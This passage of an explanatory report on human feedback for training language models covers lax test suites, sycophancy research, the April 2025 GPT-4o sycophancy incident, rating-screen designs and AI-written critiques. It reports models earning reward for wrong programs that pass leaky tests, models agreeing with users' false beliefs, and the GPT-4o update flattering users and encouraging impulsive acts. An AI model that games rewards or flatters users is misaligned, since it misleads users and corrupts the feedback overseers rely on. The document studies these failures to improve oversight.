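A newer experiment suggests that training with lax tests doesn't always teach models new mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), researchers trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. They checked 2,821 suspect programs that had earned a reward and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. But the rate of such programs reached its long-run level within the first training steps, and the models had produced the same wrong programs before training. The tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the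 models already made. Human raters didn't judge these programs, so the experiment can't show whether the programs became more convincing.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with what the user already believes, is a second way for a model to get approval without being right. Suppose a user writes, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859, didn't it?" The model can answer yes, or it can correct the date to 1869 and risk annoying the user.

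In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in Anthropic's collection. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues add that the preference remained after Sharma's team accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. This is evidence of a shared error in human labels, but the data were collected in 2022 or earlier.

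Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic. Take a prompt with a false belief in it, and let p be the share of the old model's replies that agree with the user:

change in the share that agree = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones. Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀ and reduces it if m₁ is smaller. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training can increase its agreement only slightly unless the scores differ enormously, as in the Suez calculation. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores when training is strong.

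Under light training, only the average scores matter, and these depend on how raters compare agreeing replies with correcting ones. Raters can prefer agreement most of the time and still produce average scores that favour correction. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it is slightly below zero, so an ideal reward model would slightly favour correction on average.

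The researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of N replies, increasing N made the chosen replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version before that training.

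So optimisation can push a model towards the truth or away from it, and on most of these prompts the reward models favoured the truth. The test began with finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of that preference came from human labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports another case in which a flawed reward didn't make the model worse. The model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before ordinary training on the flawed reward and 47.9% after. Labelling the training examples by how strict the evaluator was, then asking for answers that would suit a strict one, cut the rate to 21.6% on average, though three of the nine runs didn't learn to do this.

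### Paid raters and users

Ratings may depend heavily on whether the rater also wrote the question. A user who wrote "1859, didn't it?" about the canal already believes that date and may like a reply simply because it agrees with her, while a rater judging someone else's question has no stake in the date. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from people who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

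The usual division into paid raters and users doesn't quite match this one.

| Feedback | Who judges | Whose question | What they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts in the reading task | Recruited evaluators | Someone else's | A verdict on one argument |
| Anthropic's 2022 collection | Paid raters | Their own | A choice between two replies |
| ChatbotArena | Users | Their own | A choice between two answers |
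| Thumbs in ChatGPT | Users | Their own | Approval or disapproval of one reply |

Anthropic's raters held the conversations they judged, so the preference that Sharma and colleagues found may be stronger in that data than in data from raters who see other people's prompts. The table also complicates the rebuttal. Chandna and colleagues contrast paid raters' feedback with users', but their rerun used a reward model trained on users' votes. The model still became more accurate, at least in a task with a clear right answer and the passage in view.

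Users may be poor judges of answers that flatter them, because a person who feels more confident and doesn't know she is wrong has good reason to give a high rating. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with feedback from an AI system. Those whose guesses it confirmed became 9.5 points more confident on average, while those whose guesses it contradicted became 20.6 points less confident. Sycophantic feedback also made people less likely to find the rule.

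### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

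The checks before release failed in the way the three measures predict. OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Both the new training signal and the user trial depended on whether users liked the replies, so the trial was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please them.

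This is the clearest case of feedback making a widely used model worse, but it is weak evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and reports no training run without those ratings. It also doesn't say what the main reward signal was, so the episode doesn't show that paid raters' labels protect a model from sycophancy. The episode supports Chandna and colleagues' distinction only by showing that adding users' clicks to other rewards can go wrong.

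### A replication that would settle the dispute

A new experiment would have to separate the effect of the missing passage from the effect of raters' weaknesses. It could train four versions of the reading model from the same starting model and with the same instructions, giving the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, only the language model, only the reward model, or neither. The reward model should learn from paid raters who worked under time pressure, because their labels are the ones in dispute. A further version trained on votes from people who wrote their own questions would test whether users' feedback is worse.

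New raters would then check the answers against the passage without knowing which version produced them. If Wen and colleagues are right, raters should approve more wrong answers after RLHF even when both models had the full text. If the missing text caused the effect, the increase should appear only in the versions that lacked it. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

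The study would need more than the original 250 questions. If accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, about 36 of the 250 would be wrong both before and after training if the mistakes are unrelated, and at most 70 if they overlap completely. That is too few to detect anything but a very large change in what raters approve. It would also help to report how many wrong answers reach users in total, because a model that is wrong half as often but twice as convincing when wrong leaves people with the same number of false beliefs.

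A quicker first step would be to show human raters the arguments from the rerun Chandna and colleagues have already done. The original human study took 150 hours, and covering only one task and one reward model should take less.

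## Comparison formats that make raters examine the alternatives

A company can try to improve its labels by changing the screen raters use. The simplest screen shows two answers and asks which is better, so a rater can finish after reading one sentence of answer A. Other formats require more work before a rater can submit a verdict, such as scoring each answer or citing a source for a disputed fact. Lambert describes designing these screens as more art than science, because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to them affect people.

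### Scoring each answer on its own

In this format the rater sees the prompt with one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 7. She sees the other answer later or not at all, and the developer works out the preference by comparing the scores. Answer A can't anchor her judgement of B if she hasn't seen A, and she can't skip B, because B needs a score too. But in the Suez pair, the date in B is her best warning that the date in A may be wrong, and a rater who sees only A has little reason to doubt it.

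In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowd workers scored answers one at a time, and thirteen others chose between the two answers or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three. The verdicts from the two formats matched on only 40.6% of pairs.

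Most mismatches involved a tie. Scores and direct choices favoured opposite answers on 14.2% of pairs, while on another 45.0% one format produced a preference and the other a tie. Scores produced more ties than direct choices did (40.8% of pairs against 30.9%), partly because most answers scored above 4, where the scale has only a few numbers.

Much of what Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem may be ordinary disagreement between people. Within the comparison format, they also measured how well a fourth worker's choices matched the majority of the other three. They gave half a point when only one side had said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1%, so changing the format lowered agreement about as much as changing the rater. Two majorities should match better than a majority and a single worker, so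 the format probably has some effect of its own. Combining the formats doesn't obviously help. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled their students' labels from both, agreement was about the same as with comparisons alone.

It is unclear why raters judge differently in the two formats. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, raters favor dense answers when they score and accurate ones when they compare. But in an example from the paper's main text, raters preferred the denser answer in a comparison and marked it down when they scored it alone.

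The choice of format also affects how good a trained model looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Direct comparison may overstate the gains from training on comparisons, or separate scores may be too coarse to show the improvement.

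When a prompt has many answers, scoring each one takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair: five answers need five scores but form ten pairs. A project can also collect both kinds of feedback. Termignon and colleagues describe how visitors to the French voting website react to single messages and also vote on whole conversations.

### Ranking several answers at once

A rater who has to rank five answers can't stop at the first acceptable one, because she must also place the other four. Ranking therefore reduces satisficing, but one misjudgement can make several preference pairs wrong. If she ranks a fluent wrong answer above four correct ones, four of the ten resulting pairs are wrong.

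In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested ranking on short texts that three programs had generated from sets of facts. Crowd workers judged 100 texts from each program in three ways. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference text has a fixed number and raters give double that number to a text that seems twice as good. The third was RankME, the researchers' own method, in which raters do this for all the competing texts together, so that their numbers also rank the texts.

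The researchers also varied whether raters judged overall quality on the same screen as naturalness and informativeness or in a separate task. The table shows how much raters agreed about quality, measured by the intra-class correlation, which is 1 when their scores are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Format | Three questions together | Quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.02 | 0.41 |
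| Magnitude estimation | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| RankME | 0.10 | 0.68 |

RankME gave the most consistent ratings, but asking the questions separately improved consistency far more than ranking did. When the questions were asked together, RankME was less consistent than plain magnitude estimation. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, and raters can judge a short text against a set of facts much more easily than a long answer whose facts they don't know.

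Comparing every system with every other soon takes too many judgements, since n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a contest between 21 systems, which would have needed 210 pairings for each set of facts. The organisers instead showed raters five randomly chosen texts at a time and allowed ties. Novikova and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates each system's strength from a sample of comparisons and adjusts the estimate most after a surprising result. It ranked the three systems they tested in the same order as the full data did. Such shortcuts suit a contest, where only the final ranking matters. A reward model learns from the label on each pair, so an estimate of which system is better overall doesn't replace a careful judgement of two particular answers.

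*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from a trial at Google. The six trained raters had spent at least six months judging summaries. On the old screen they picked the best of five summaries. On the new one they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, and could click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries. For each screen, three raters judged each of 500 documents. With the new screen, agreement between raters on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, and the work took longer.

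The pilot introduced ranking and highlighting together, so it can't show which was to blame. The raters also knew the old screen well, and kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 judgements on the new one. Raters decided how many summaries to rank, so someone in a hurry could still rank only one. All six praised the highlighting in writing, although one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please an employer, which is a good reason to judge a format by how raters use it.

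### Random order and reversed order

Showing the two answers in random order takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make raters read more. Suppose a rater picks the first answer without reading the second in 30% of pairs, and picks the better answer in the rest. If the better answer always comes second, she is wrong 30% of the time. With random order she is wrong 15% of the time, and her mistakes no longer favour answers from a particular source. Randomising therefore turns an error that raters share into a random one, which more labels can average out.

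The software should randomize the order of the answers separately for each rater. If it randomizes once per pair and shows all five raters the same order, their mistakes on that pair will still tend to favor the same answer.

Reversing the order goes further, because it identifies the affected verdicts. The rater judges each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the verdict is suspect if the rater picks the same position both times. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, recording "equal" whenever its verdict changed with the order. The published instructions let the model choose only one output or the other, so position presumably decided the verdict in all of the 47.1% of pairs recorded as equal. With human raters, the method doubles the work, and a rater who remembers the first verdict may repeat it.

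Scoring each answer separately is an easier way to check whether raters prefer the first position. In the comparisons that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected, the answer listed first won 43% of the time and the second 37%. When students scored each answer on its own, the answers listed first in the comparisons also got the top score more often (23% against 16%), so the researchers concluded that those answers were better.

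### Ties and "both wrong"

Lambert shows two common scales for comparing answers. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale like Anthropic's has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. This prevents her from avoiding a close decision, but it also forces her to prefer one answer when both are wrong.

On a hard task, both answers in a pair are often wrong. If each is correct 30% of the time, independently of the other, both are wrong in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs.

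| Each answer is correct | Both wrong | One correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% of the time | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% of the time | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 90% of the time | 1% | 18% | 81% |

In the top row, even a rater who never misses an error can choose by correctness in only 42 of 100 pairs. In another 49, both answers are wrong, so a forced choice records only which one seemed better. The real share of pairs with two wrong answers is probably higher, because two answers from one model tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the model is right 55% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half, its average is still 30%, but both answers are wrong in 55% of pairs.

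If the alternative to answer A in the Suez pair were "I believe it opened in 1871", both dates would be wrong. A rater who has to choose would probably pick A because it is fuller and more confident, which would give the reward model another example of a confident error being preferred. A forced choice between wrong answers can still be useful, since a date that is off by two years is better than one that is off by a century, but the label doesn't record that both answers are wrong.

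An ordinary tie button doesn't distinguish between two good answers, two bad ones and a rater who can't tell, so the developer needs a separate button for each. The standard formula for reward models also doesn't account for ties, and Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" pair before training on comparisons. A "both wrong" label could still be used for training. Lambert mentions methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, that learn from single answers marked good or bad, and these could treat the label as two bad marks.

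Extra buttons such as "don't know" or "equal" let a hurried rater avoid choosing between the answers. Few labellers used "don't know" in the experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, but people use ties far more often. Students chose "no preference" in 20% of their comparisons, and the combined verdict of Bansal and colleagues' workers was "equal" on 30.9% of pairs. A company could require a rater who clicks "both wrong" to mark the error in each answer, so that using the button takes longer than making an ordinary choice.

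### Answering the question first

A rater can still start from the model's text when ties are allowed and the order of the answers is random. A stricter format hides both answers until she has typed her own. For the Suez prompt, she would type a year or "don't know".

The idea comes from research on decisions made with a computer's advice. Researchers in that field use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step at the moment of decision that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) cites clinical studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

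In their own experiment, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the figures below are for meals on which the suggestion was wrong.

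| What participants saw | Found the right ingredient | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 49% | – |
| Suggestion immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 48% |

When the suggestion was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than those who had no suggestion. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference (57% against 56%). If it helped when the suggestion was wrong but left the total unchanged, it must also have made people reject some good suggestions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

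On average, the forcing designs lowered user approval only modestly. On five-point scales, participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Participants also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them often, but neither difference was significant. The drop in approval was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thought, whose willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. These people also benefited more. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a non-significant rise from 3% to 6% among the others. People did best on these wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its rating screen by asking raters which they prefer may choose a less effective one.

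In preference rating, having raters type their own answer before reading the responses is useful even if they type "don't know". A rater who has just typed that can't tell herself, on reading "1859", that she knew the date all along. But a rater who types "1859" from memory has her own answer to defend, and may reject B's correct date with more conviction than she would have without this step. The step also doesn't help with a request to write a story, because there is no answer to type in advance.

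### Checking the answers claim by claim

A reader can miss a false statement when it appears among several true ones in a confidently written paragraph. Splitting the paragraph into separate claims puts the false one on its own line, with less surrounding prose to make it seem right.

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a rating screen on this principle. GPT-4 breaks each answer into single statements, keeping the original words where possible. A second program fades the statements that seem less relevant to the prompt, and lines connect similar statements in the two answers. For the Suez pair, a line labelled "opening" might connect "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" with "It was 1869", so the rater would see the contradiction without having to search for it. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the rater can switch between the statements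 and the full text, and then chooses between the two answers as in an ordinary comparison, so a company can use the result for training as usual.

Shi and colleagues tested the screen on 160 people, who each judged ten pairs from Anthropic's collection, five with it and five with a plain screen. People's choices matched the original labels 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them (p = 0.029). The claim screen added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, or 6 pence at the study's pay of £6 for half an hour.

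This is direct evidence from preference rating, but it concerns agreement with earlier raters rather than whether the answers were true. If an Anthropic rater had chosen a fluent error in 2022, a participant who noticed the error and chose the other answer counted as wrong. The researchers had also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs of answers that differed greatly in length, so participants had less chance to make mistakes because they lacked knowledge or were swayed by length.

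The raters most prone to premature acceptance may have gained least. Shi and colleagues excluded people who answered in under ten seconds. When they also excluded those who were fully certain, the gain rose to 6.4 points, so the fully certain raters benefited less than the rest. A rater who has settled on an answer may see no need to open a list of claims.

The researchers' simulation also found that claims help unreliable raters most, though its design may favour that result. A language model scored the answers, and a formula turned the scores into choices:

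P(A chosen) = sigmoid( k · (s(A) − s(B)) )

Here s is an answer's score and k sets how consistently the simulated rater follows the scores. For the claim format, the published formula adds up the scores of all the claims, although the text describes the result as an average. Adding the scores makes the difference between two answers larger. If two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.7 and k is 1, the rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer instead has ten claims, scored 0.8 each in one and 0.7 each in the other, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time without judging more carefully.

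The DxHF screen separates an answer's claims but doesn't show whether they are true, so a fact-check also needs a source for each claim that matters, as in OpenAI's WebGPT project. Counting the supported claims isn't enough. Suppose answer A makes three claims, two of them true, and answer B makes two, both true. Each answer has two true claims, but A is wrong about the one thing the user asked. Fading has a similar risk, since a program that misjudges relevance can fade the statement that contains the error. Shi and colleagues add that the format doesn't suit judgements of tone, coherence or style.

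### Scoring a rubric before the overall verdict

A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, that the rater judges one by one. Having raters complete it before they make an overall choice is meant to stop a good impression from determining that choice by itself. Hosking and colleagues suspected that a list of errors had this effect on their raters, but they couldn't confirm it from their comparison.

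The rubric fails when the rater fills it in to fit a verdict she has already reached. Suppose accuracy counts for up to 3 points, and completeness and clarity for up to 1 each. A rater who has checked the date might score answer A at 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and answer B at 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. A rater who already likes A gives it full marks for accuracy and a total of 5. She has made the same mistake she could have made with a single click, but the rubric makes her judgment look more careful.

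The RankME experiment suggests how to make this harder. On the six-point scale, ratings of naturalness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.54 when raters gave both on one screen. The correlation was −0.01 when the ratings came from separate tasks and raters of naturalness couldn't see the facts the text was supposed to convey. Informativeness and quality remained closely related even in separate tasks, which the researchers think is probably because raters could see the facts in both. So separating the tasks may not be enough if they show the same material. Noisy ratings also partly explain the low correlation for naturalness, since raters agreed poorly about it in every format.

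For the Suez pair, one rater would check "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" without seeing the surrounding text, and another would judge clarity without being asked about dates. Each pair then needs at least two rating tasks. Someone must also decide in advance how much each criterion counts, or the second rater's preference for A can still outweigh the first rater's finding about the date.

Narrower questions can also reveal differences that don't show up in answers to a general one. When Novikova and colleagues asked separately about missing and added information, a different system ranked first on each question. A criterion such as "accuracy" might likewise work better as two questions, one about false statements and one about omissions.

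### Writing a reason before choosing

Many projects ask raters for a reason along with their choice. A rater who chooses answer A first can defend it with whatever comes to mind, and Wu's participants defended even answers they had rejected. Asking for the reason first helps only if the question requires her to look at both answers. "Why is your answer better?" invites her to defend her choice, so a better question is "What is the most important fact on which the two answers differ?", which she can't answer from A alone.

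For the Suez pair, a useful reply would be "A gives 1859 and B gives 1869". An employer can use pairs with known errors to check whether raters name the right difference, which is easier than judging whether a general reason is sincere. But naming the difference doesn't establish which date is right, and a rater can name it and still choose A for its tone. She also may not consider the questions in the order they appear on the screen.

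Recording how often raters change their minds can show whether the writing step affects their choices. In the trial by Gooding and colleagues, the new screen logged how often raters changed their top choice. These changes were related to how well raters agreed, and the researchers interpret them as a sign of uncertainty. A company could ask a random group of raters for a provisional choice before they write. If hardly any of them change it afterwards, even on pairs with known errors, the writing has little effect on their choices. The company should ask only some raters, because stating a choice early may commit people to it.

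### A protocol for one factual comparison

The formats can be combined. The table follows a rater through the Suez pair and marks where the support for each step comes from.

| Step | What the rater does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer first | Sees only the prompt and types "1869?" or "don't know" | Borrowed from the meal experiment |
| 2. Read both answers | Sees A and B in an order drawn for her alone | Standard in preference rating, but balances errors without prompting a check |
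| 3. Find the conflict | Opens the linked claims and marks 1859 against 1869 | Tested in preference rating, against earlier raters' labels |
| 4. Check a source | Finds the opening date and pastes the sentence that gives it | Used for WebGPT in an easier form, with no clear gain in agreement |
| 5. Score the rest | Judges completeness and clarity on a new screen, with the factual finding fixed | Mostly borrowed from RankME's short texts |
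| 6. Argue both sides | Writes one reason for choosing A and one for B | Borrowed from advice against premature closure |
| 7. Choose | Picks A, B, "equally good", "both wrong" or "can't tell" | Ties are common in preference rating; "both wrong" rests on the arithmetic above |

Step 4 matters most for this pair because the earlier steps can show the rater that a date needs checking, but she can learn which date is right only from the source. The sentence she pastes should mention the canal's opening. Otherwise, she could take any page about the canal that contains "1859" as confirmation of the wrong answer. If she then chooses A, the label comes with a record that she knew the correct date, and the developer can decide whether to accept her priorities.

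A trial should randomly assign raters to the full protocol, to a plain comparison, and to versions that each leave out one step. The pairs should include answers with known errors and answers without errors. Gooding and colleagues' result suggests that raters need time to get used to a new screen before measurement begins.

Whether the protocol is worth its cost depends on the kind of error it removes. If it takes five minutes and a plain comparison takes two, the same money buys 40% as many labels, so the protocol saves money only if it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of more than 2.5. If mistakes are random, the formula for flipped labels applies. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% reduces the labels needed by a factor of 2.25, which is not quite enough, but cutting it to 15% reduces them by a factor of about 3, which is. On pairs where most raters fall for the same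 fluent answer, buying more quick labels doesn't help. A company could therefore use the plain comparison for most of its data and the long protocol where the linked claims show that two answers conflict over a fact, although it would then miss pairs in which both answers make the same mistake.

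## Whether AI critiques help raters or give them a new anchor

Better rating screens still leave most of the checking to the rater, who may lack the time or knowledge for it. A language model could do part of this work by writing a critique, a short text that points out faults in an answer. A good critique of answer A in the Suez pair would be: "The canal opened in 1869, not 1859, which is the year digging began." The rater then knows which claim to check and can confirm the objection with one search.

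Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI paper, that assistance can help because verifying a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the formula for missed errors, 1 − c · d, a critique can raise d, the chance that a check succeeds, because the rater knows where to look. It may also raise c, the chance that the rater checks at all, because people are more willing to make a quick check than a slow one.

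But a critique can also lower c, because it too is fluent text from a language model, and a rater who approves plausible answers without checking them may approve plausible objections the same way. If a critique of answer B included the sentence "The canal opened in 1859, so this date is wrong", a rater who believed it would choose A more confidently than before. If the critique of A covered only its style, she might assume that A's date had been checked and found correct.

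Showing raters the same AI critique can also make each of them more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so that their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all five instead always follow the same critique, which is right 80% of the time, each rater becomes ten points more accurate, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. Those mistakes favour whatever kind of answer the critic overrates, and a reward model can learn that preference.

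### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. Raters had to write down every fault they could find in a summary. Some summaries came from the model, some from people who summarised honestly, and some from the same people when asked to plant a flaw that was hard to detect. For each kind of summary, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt them with a click. Raters had no time limit.

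Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more faults and took little extra time. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without critiques. Both rates have a standard error of about five points.

Some of the extra faults could have been false objections that raters adopted without thinking. To check, the researchers had the people who planted the flaws judge the other objections. These judges accepted objections from both groups at a similar rate, 71% for assisted raters and 73% for raters working alone. But assisted raters wrote more objections, both valid and invalid. The published figures imply that valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

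The researchers had first tried critiques on choosing between answers, the task that RLHF depends on. They used the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate by this measure, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because detecting an effect took so much labelling. Their gold label may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who noticed an error thanks to a critique would have counted as wrong if all five people had missed it.

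### Critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained with RLHF to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered program. Knowing the bug made it easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. The researchers also asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

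One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT's critique was that files in another folder with a name that also starts with "/safedir" would pass.

CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into programs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a program. For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

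CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

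A higher λ selects longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also describe more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would help raters most. The best balance probably depends on how easily a rater can dismiss a false objection. A rater can test a claim that a program crashes by running it, but checking an obscure claim about an unfamiliar code library may take as long as checking the whole program.

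Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique helped mainly by filtering its comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote without help.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, people who re-rated "flawless" answers gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

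This comparison probably overstates the benefit of critiques. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were probably worse than average. The comparison also had no gold label to show whether reviewers had confirmed an error or simply believed the critique.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's help raters should see. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, then used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that reached that verdict as its confidence.

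Across 1,918 sentences with gold labels, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted raters. The researchers focused on these sentences because human raters could still improve accuracy there.

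They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the assistant's output. The table compares the main displays with unassisted rating on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
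| Search results and quoted evidence | Higher (79.3% against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Verdict, reasoning and evidence | Higher (about 85%) | Lower |
| Two opposing cases | No significant change | No significant change |

In this experiment, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning with its verdict did best when the assistant was right, but they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The explanation made raters more vulnerable to the assistant's mistakes, even though it let them see where the assistant went wrong.

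Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. Both evidence and a verdict alone helped when the assistant was right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted raters and those who saw evidence did slightly better, but neither difference was significant. The Suez pair suggests why evidence may be safer than a verdict. Suppose the assistant finds the sentence "Work on the canal began in 1859" and concludes that answer A is correct. A rater who sees the conclusion and a confident argument for it may accept both. If she sees only the quotation, she has to work out what it implies, and may notice that it is about the digging. Evidence can still mislead her if the assistant quotes only passages that favour one side.

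Overall accuracy was 73.3% with quoted evidence and 69.3% without help (p = 0.023). The size of this gain is uncertain because the unassisted figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 67%. Nine displays were tested, so even if none had any effect, the chance of at least one reaching this p-value would be roughly one in five, assuming independent comparisons.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence. They used the raters' majority vote for the 280 doubtful sentences and the assistant's verdict for the rest, and reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set. The same method with unassisted raters had reached 89.3%. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, and earlier participants could join the later round, so practice may explain some of the gain.

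By the third round, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences. Showing these practised raters the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. Employers who keep the same raters for months should retest any assistance as the raters improve.

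Quotations may also help less when raters already have the source. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations to some critiques of summaries, raters saved a little under a minute but found no more faults. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved nearly as much time.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

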